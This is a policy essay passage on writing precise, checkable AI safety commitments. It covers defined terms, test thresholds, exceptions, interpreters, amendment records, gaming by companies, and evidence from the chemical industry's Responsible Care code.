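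Key terms need published definitions before a dispute starts, so that a company can't produce a convenient one later. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, people argued over whether it had broken a promise. According to the online post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Dario Amodei had given the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", though this was never a hard public commitment. One reader commented that Anthropic quite possibly had an internal definition of the phrase that was compatible with the release. Nobody outside the company could check this, because Anthropic had not published a definition.

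Definitions also give the wrong result in some borderline cases. If Hazel defines a major model as one trained with at least twice the computing power of the last, it will have to test any model that meets that threshold, even one that is no more capable. It still won't have to test version 4.5, which was built on the same base model as 4.0.

Even with defined terms, a promise needs a test with a clear yes-or-no answer. Otherwise, people will agree on what the words mean and still argue about whether a company has done enough. Wang and colleagues want each commitment to state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. The details can go in an appendix to keep the main text readable.

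The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes a test in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, some with an AI model and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. A company could promise extra safeguards if the increase reaches 10 percentage points, and two outsiders with the results would agree on whether it had. But such tests are slow and expensive, and a model that gives novices little help might still help experts a great deal.

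### What can change the duty

The 10-point increase needs a baseline. If the baseline is the best model already on sale, each company's threshold moves as its rivals release new models. If each new model adds 4 points to the previous one, the increase never reaches 10 and no company ever needs the extra safeguards, even though the third model is 12 points above novices without AI. Anthropic's 2025 framework used a moving baseline, "other available tools". The drawback of a fixed baseline is that a company may have to hold back a model that gives attackers almost nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

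Triggers and exceptions also belong in the text. A company that hasn't written any exceptions will invent them under pressure, when it has the most to gain from a generous one. But a written exception can leave a promise almost as loose as having none. Under the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, a country may withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests". Abbott and colleagues note that the drafters nevertheless meant the clause as a restraint, because states might otherwise have claimed a right to leave for any reason. The European Convention on Human Rights also allows exceptions, such as for national security, but a court supervises how governments use them. An AI developer that wants an exception for reckless rivals could likewise let somebody else confirm that the rival is reckless.

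Principles also conflict, and if the drafter doesn't rank them, each company can follow whichever suits it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in principles that Anthropic had used to train AI models. One favored responses that are "less risky for humanity in the long run", and another favored respect for everyone's privacy and independence. The training method picked a principle at random for each comparison, so neither had priority. But a strict ranking can be worse. If privacy always came before health, a hospital couldn't share patient records to stop an epidemic, even if the loss of privacy was trivial.

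### What outsiders can see and decide

Even when a promise is precise, outsiders may not know whether a company has kept it. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publicly report what they have done about each commitment within, say, six months. They praise a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments beside its actions, but warn that it doesn't prove the actions were sufficient.

A company can lose a commercial advantage by publishing evidence. When OpenAI published its perplexity figures in November, Pachocki wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

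Naming an interpreter prevents a company from choosing a reading after it knows which one it needs. Anthropic took a partial step in April 2026, when it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. An interpreter whose decisions were binding would be a stronger check, but the company would have to wait for those decisions and follow some mistaken ones.

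The last choice is how the text can change. Publishing each amendment with advance notice and a copy that marks the changes prevents unannounced edits. By late May 2026, Anthropic's policy page listed eight dated versions, four of them with marked copies. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that dropped the pause commitment, had no marked copy. The amendments since 2024 took effect on the day Anthropic announced them, so outsiders could object only afterwards. Advance notice gives critics time to respond but delays urgent fixes.

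A good record of changes can show readers whether an amendment clarifies a duty, loosens it, or does both, and let them judge the reasons. In October 2024, Anthropic reported in a review of its first policy that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. In one amendment, it clarified the interval's ambiguous definition and lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

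### Experiments with many readers

Researchers can test how much clearer wording helps by giving the same rule to several readers. He et al. used AI models as the readers. They reworded 56 principles that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023, turning them into rules such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five models then judged whether a chatbot's replies in real conversations complied with each rule.

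For 20 of the 56 rules, the five models failed to reach a unanimous judgment in more than half of the conversations. A rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit" divided them in over 85%, not far from the roughly 94% expected if each model had tossed a coin. Even occasional disagreement can produce frequent splits, because a single dissenter is enough to prevent unanimity. If each model independently departed from the usual reading only 13% of the time, the group would still split in half of the conversations.

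Telling all five models to use the same method of interpretation usually reduced their disagreement. He et al. tested 12 methods adapted from legal practice, such as keeping strictly to the words or reading them broadly in light of their purpose. On the five rules with the most disagreement, the models generally disagreed most, or nearly most, when they were given no method. But only a few methods reduced disagreement on the rule about humanity's benefit.

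A drafter can easily apply this idea by adding an instruction for doubtful cases. Hazel could have written, "If there is reasonable doubt about whether a model is major, we will treat it as major." The engineers might still disagree about what "major" means, but their disagreement would then be a reason to test.

He and colleagues also tested redrafting. They had one model read five other rules in each of the 12 ways, and a second revise the rules to bring the readings closer together. They measured disagreement with entropy, which for yes-or-no judgments by 12 readers is 0 if all agree, 0.41 if one dissents and 1 if they split evenly.

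| Original rule: the response must | Redraft: the response must | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" | 0.337 | 0.016 |
| "respect everyone's privacy" and other rights | "not infringe upon anyone's privacy" or other rights | 0.345 | 0.096 |
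| "respect the right to freedom of thought" and related freedoms | "not contain any content that violates" those freedoms | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| "discourage and oppose torture" and other cruelty | "not promote or condone torture" or other cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |

These are averages over 5,000 conversations that the redrafting model had not seen. In the first row, the original's figure is equivalent to one dissenter in every conversation, and the redraft's to one dissenter in about one of every 12 or 13 conversations.

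The improvement is large, but some of it seems to come from weaker duties. A pasta recipe doesn't discourage or oppose torture, so under the original rule a strict reader could fail it and a relaxed one could pass it. Both would pass it under the redraft, which no longer requires opposition. Seven people compared the versions for He and colleagues, and most saw no substantial change of meaning in these redrafts, though a company's lawyers would distinguish a duty to oppose something from a duty not to promote it.

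The redraft about global risks is puzzling, because "harm to humanity" is hardly more exact than "threats to humanity". Perhaps the readers agreed because they gave nearly every ordinary conversation the same verdict. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes judgments more consistent but doesn't guarantee that they match the rulemaker's intent. Unlike Hazel's head of product, the AI readers also had nothing to gain from either answer. The experiment therefore measures how much good-faith readings of a rule differ, not how far someone will stretch a word.

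### Two redrafts on the same facts

Consider Cedar again, with its free model and its $90 billion in annual profit. Its original promise is "We will share the benefits of our AI as broadly as possible." A redraft might read:

"By June 30 each year, Cedar will pay 10% of its audited profit from the previous year in cash to households in countries that the World Bank classes as low-income. Free products do not count toward this amount. An outside auditor will publish the amount paid and decide disputes about this promise. Cedar will give a year's notice of any change to the promise and publish a copy with the change marked."

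| What Cedar does | Original | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Provides free access and pays nothing | Arguable | Broken, since it owes $9 billion |
| Puts $9 billion into its own fund, which pays the households $1 billion | Arguable | Broken, since it still owes $8 billion |
| Moves patents to a separate company with the same shareholders, which cuts its profit to $20 billion, and pays $2 billion | Arguable | Kept |
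| Uses its AI to develop a malaria vaccine, gives the vaccine away and pays nothing | Probably kept | Broken |

The redraft gives a definite answer every time, but the last two answers are poor. Cedar passes after hiding most of its profit and fails after doing something that may be worth far more than $9 billion. The drafter also had to choose what sharing means. Someone who thinks Cedar owes people a vote or a stake in the company will find the redraft no better than the original.

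For race avoidance, let Dogwood and Elm both promise, "We will not let competition weaken our safety testing." Their redraft reads:

"Before we release any model that cost more than $100 million to train, outside testers will run the tests in the appendix for at least 60 days and publish the results. We may shorten this to 30 days, but only after the testers confirm that another developer has released a comparable model without such tests."

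| What happens | Original | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Dogwood stops testing after 25 days because a newspaper reports that Elm will release a model next week | Arguable, since Dogwood may say 25 days was enough | Broken |
| The testers confirm that a rival has released an untested model, and Dogwood stops after 35 days | Arguable | Kept |
| Elm trains two models for $90 million each, sells them as one product and tests neither | Arguable | Kept |
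| Elm tests for 60 days while training its next model twice as fast | Probably kept | Kept |

Unlike the original, the redraft can give Dogwood less reason to fear being the only careful lab, by letting it read the testers' results on Elm's models. But both versions cover only testing, so neither prevents a race to build more powerful models, and more precise wording about testing wouldn't change that.

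### Gaming, fewer signatures and aging

Cedar's patents and Elm's paired models are examples of gaming, which means following the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Vague wording sometimes works better than a precise rule. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally go at 50 mph and take "drive slowly" to mean 10 mph slower than usual. They would drive at 40, while a speed limit of 55 wouldn't slow them down. Similarly, a company with strict customs might do more under "avoid unsafe releases" than under a 60-day rule, but only if it already reads the phrase strictly. For most requirements and bans without an outside interpreter, Abbott and colleagues expect general wording to lead to self-interested readings.

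The 1957 treaty that founded the European Economic Community used both forms. It banned specific conduct, such as price-fixing agreements between firms, and also had a general ban on agreements that distort competition, which a court could apply to schemes nobody had foreseen. Cedar could copy this by adding, "We will not arrange our business so as to reduce this payment." Its auditor could then reject the transfer of patents. Without the auditor, Cedar would judge its own reasons for the transfer.

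Another objection is that fewer people will sign a precise text. Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that states, firms and activists often prefer softer agreements, which are less precise or subject to weaker outside authority.

Drafters could agree on general principles first and add precise rules later, as governments did to protect the ozone layer. In 1985 governments signed a binding convention with mostly general wording, which let them agree before settling the details. Two years later they added the precise Montreal Protocol. AI principles have usually lacked this second step. Drafters could set a date for it in the first text, though some signatories would probably leave when the date arrived.

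Precise tests also become outdated, and AI tests do so unusually fast. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, was a standard measure of AI models for several years. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. A company that had promised in 2020 to add safeguards at 95% would never have had to add them. Companies have since stopped reporting their MMLU scores, so outsiders who relied on them would have no evidence.

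Thresholds in computing power have a similar problem. If developers need only a third as much computing power each year for the same result, after two years they can build an equally capable model with a ninth of the original amount, and a limit on computing power would not cover that model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure of progress. He quotes a commentator at METR who doubted that perplexity was exactly right for pacing but thought it much better than computing power alone, because efficiency gains appear to explain so much of the recent acceleration.

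A drafter can add a review date, or let whoever interprets the text replace a test that no longer works. Either gives a company a chance to weaken its promise, so the text should also state what the test is for. For example, "We will test whether the model helps novices make biological weapons" can still apply after a particular test is replaced.

Companies may drop even good, precise promises. Anthropic removed its pause commitment, Google deleted its list of applications it wouldn't pursue, and OpenAI left its promise to stop competing out of its 2026 principles. Vaguer language, such as OpenAI's "benefits all of humanity", has lasted longer, perhaps partly because a company seldom needs to withdraw a sentence that allows most of what it wants to do.

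These cases are too few to show that precise promises generally don't last as long as vague ones. But they suggest that companies often have to revise a precise promise visibly, when they could have drifted from a vague one unnoticed. Critics could cite the dates when Anthropic and Google changed their wording and dispute their reasons. OpenAI's omission was less visible because the old promise stayed on its website. But making a change public did not protect any rival that had relied on the promise. Such a rival would have needed advance notice or a legal right to enforce the promise.

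### The chemical industry's code

Older industries have had more time to learn whether written codes change what companies do. Nash compared the environmental codes of US trade associations and observes that such codes appear in industries that the public and government distrust or consider unsafe. The chemical industry adopted its code, Responsible Care, in 1989, five years after a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

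Responsible Care was fairly detailed, with ten guiding principles and more than 100 management practices, and the industry's main trade association made all its members adopt it. But King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that it set standards for inputs, not results. Companies had to work toward an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" of no stated amount, so one could comply by redesigning a factory and another by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association, which had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

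King and Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members from 1990 to 1996, taking into account plant size and what the companies made. Members started out dirtier than similar companies and then improved no faster than non-members. In some of the analyses they improved more slowly, but that result is uncertain because it was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies.

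Meanwhile, the industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half. A member could therefore have pointed to a large reduction during its years in the program, even though non-members were doing at least as well. An AI company's progress report can mislead in the same way.

Without penalties, a code can also attract companies that want to look better than they are. Lenox (2004) discusses this adverse selection in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, along with the temptation to sign and then do little, or to let others do the work. King and Lenox call the result a "smoke screen" because a shared code makes careful and careless companies harder to tell apart.

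Evidence from Responsible Care suggests that outside verification may not be a reliable remedy. The program made third-party certification mandatory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions, on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

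These results don't prove that certification had no effect, but they are a reason not to expect much from audits alone. One plausible explanation is that the codes originally set no emissions level for certifiers to enforce. An AI auditor would have the same problem with a framework that promises "appropriate" safeguards.

The US nuclear industry backed its code more strongly. By the time King and Lenox wrote, its standards body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had twice sent its assessment of a plant to the government regulator. The regulator could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.
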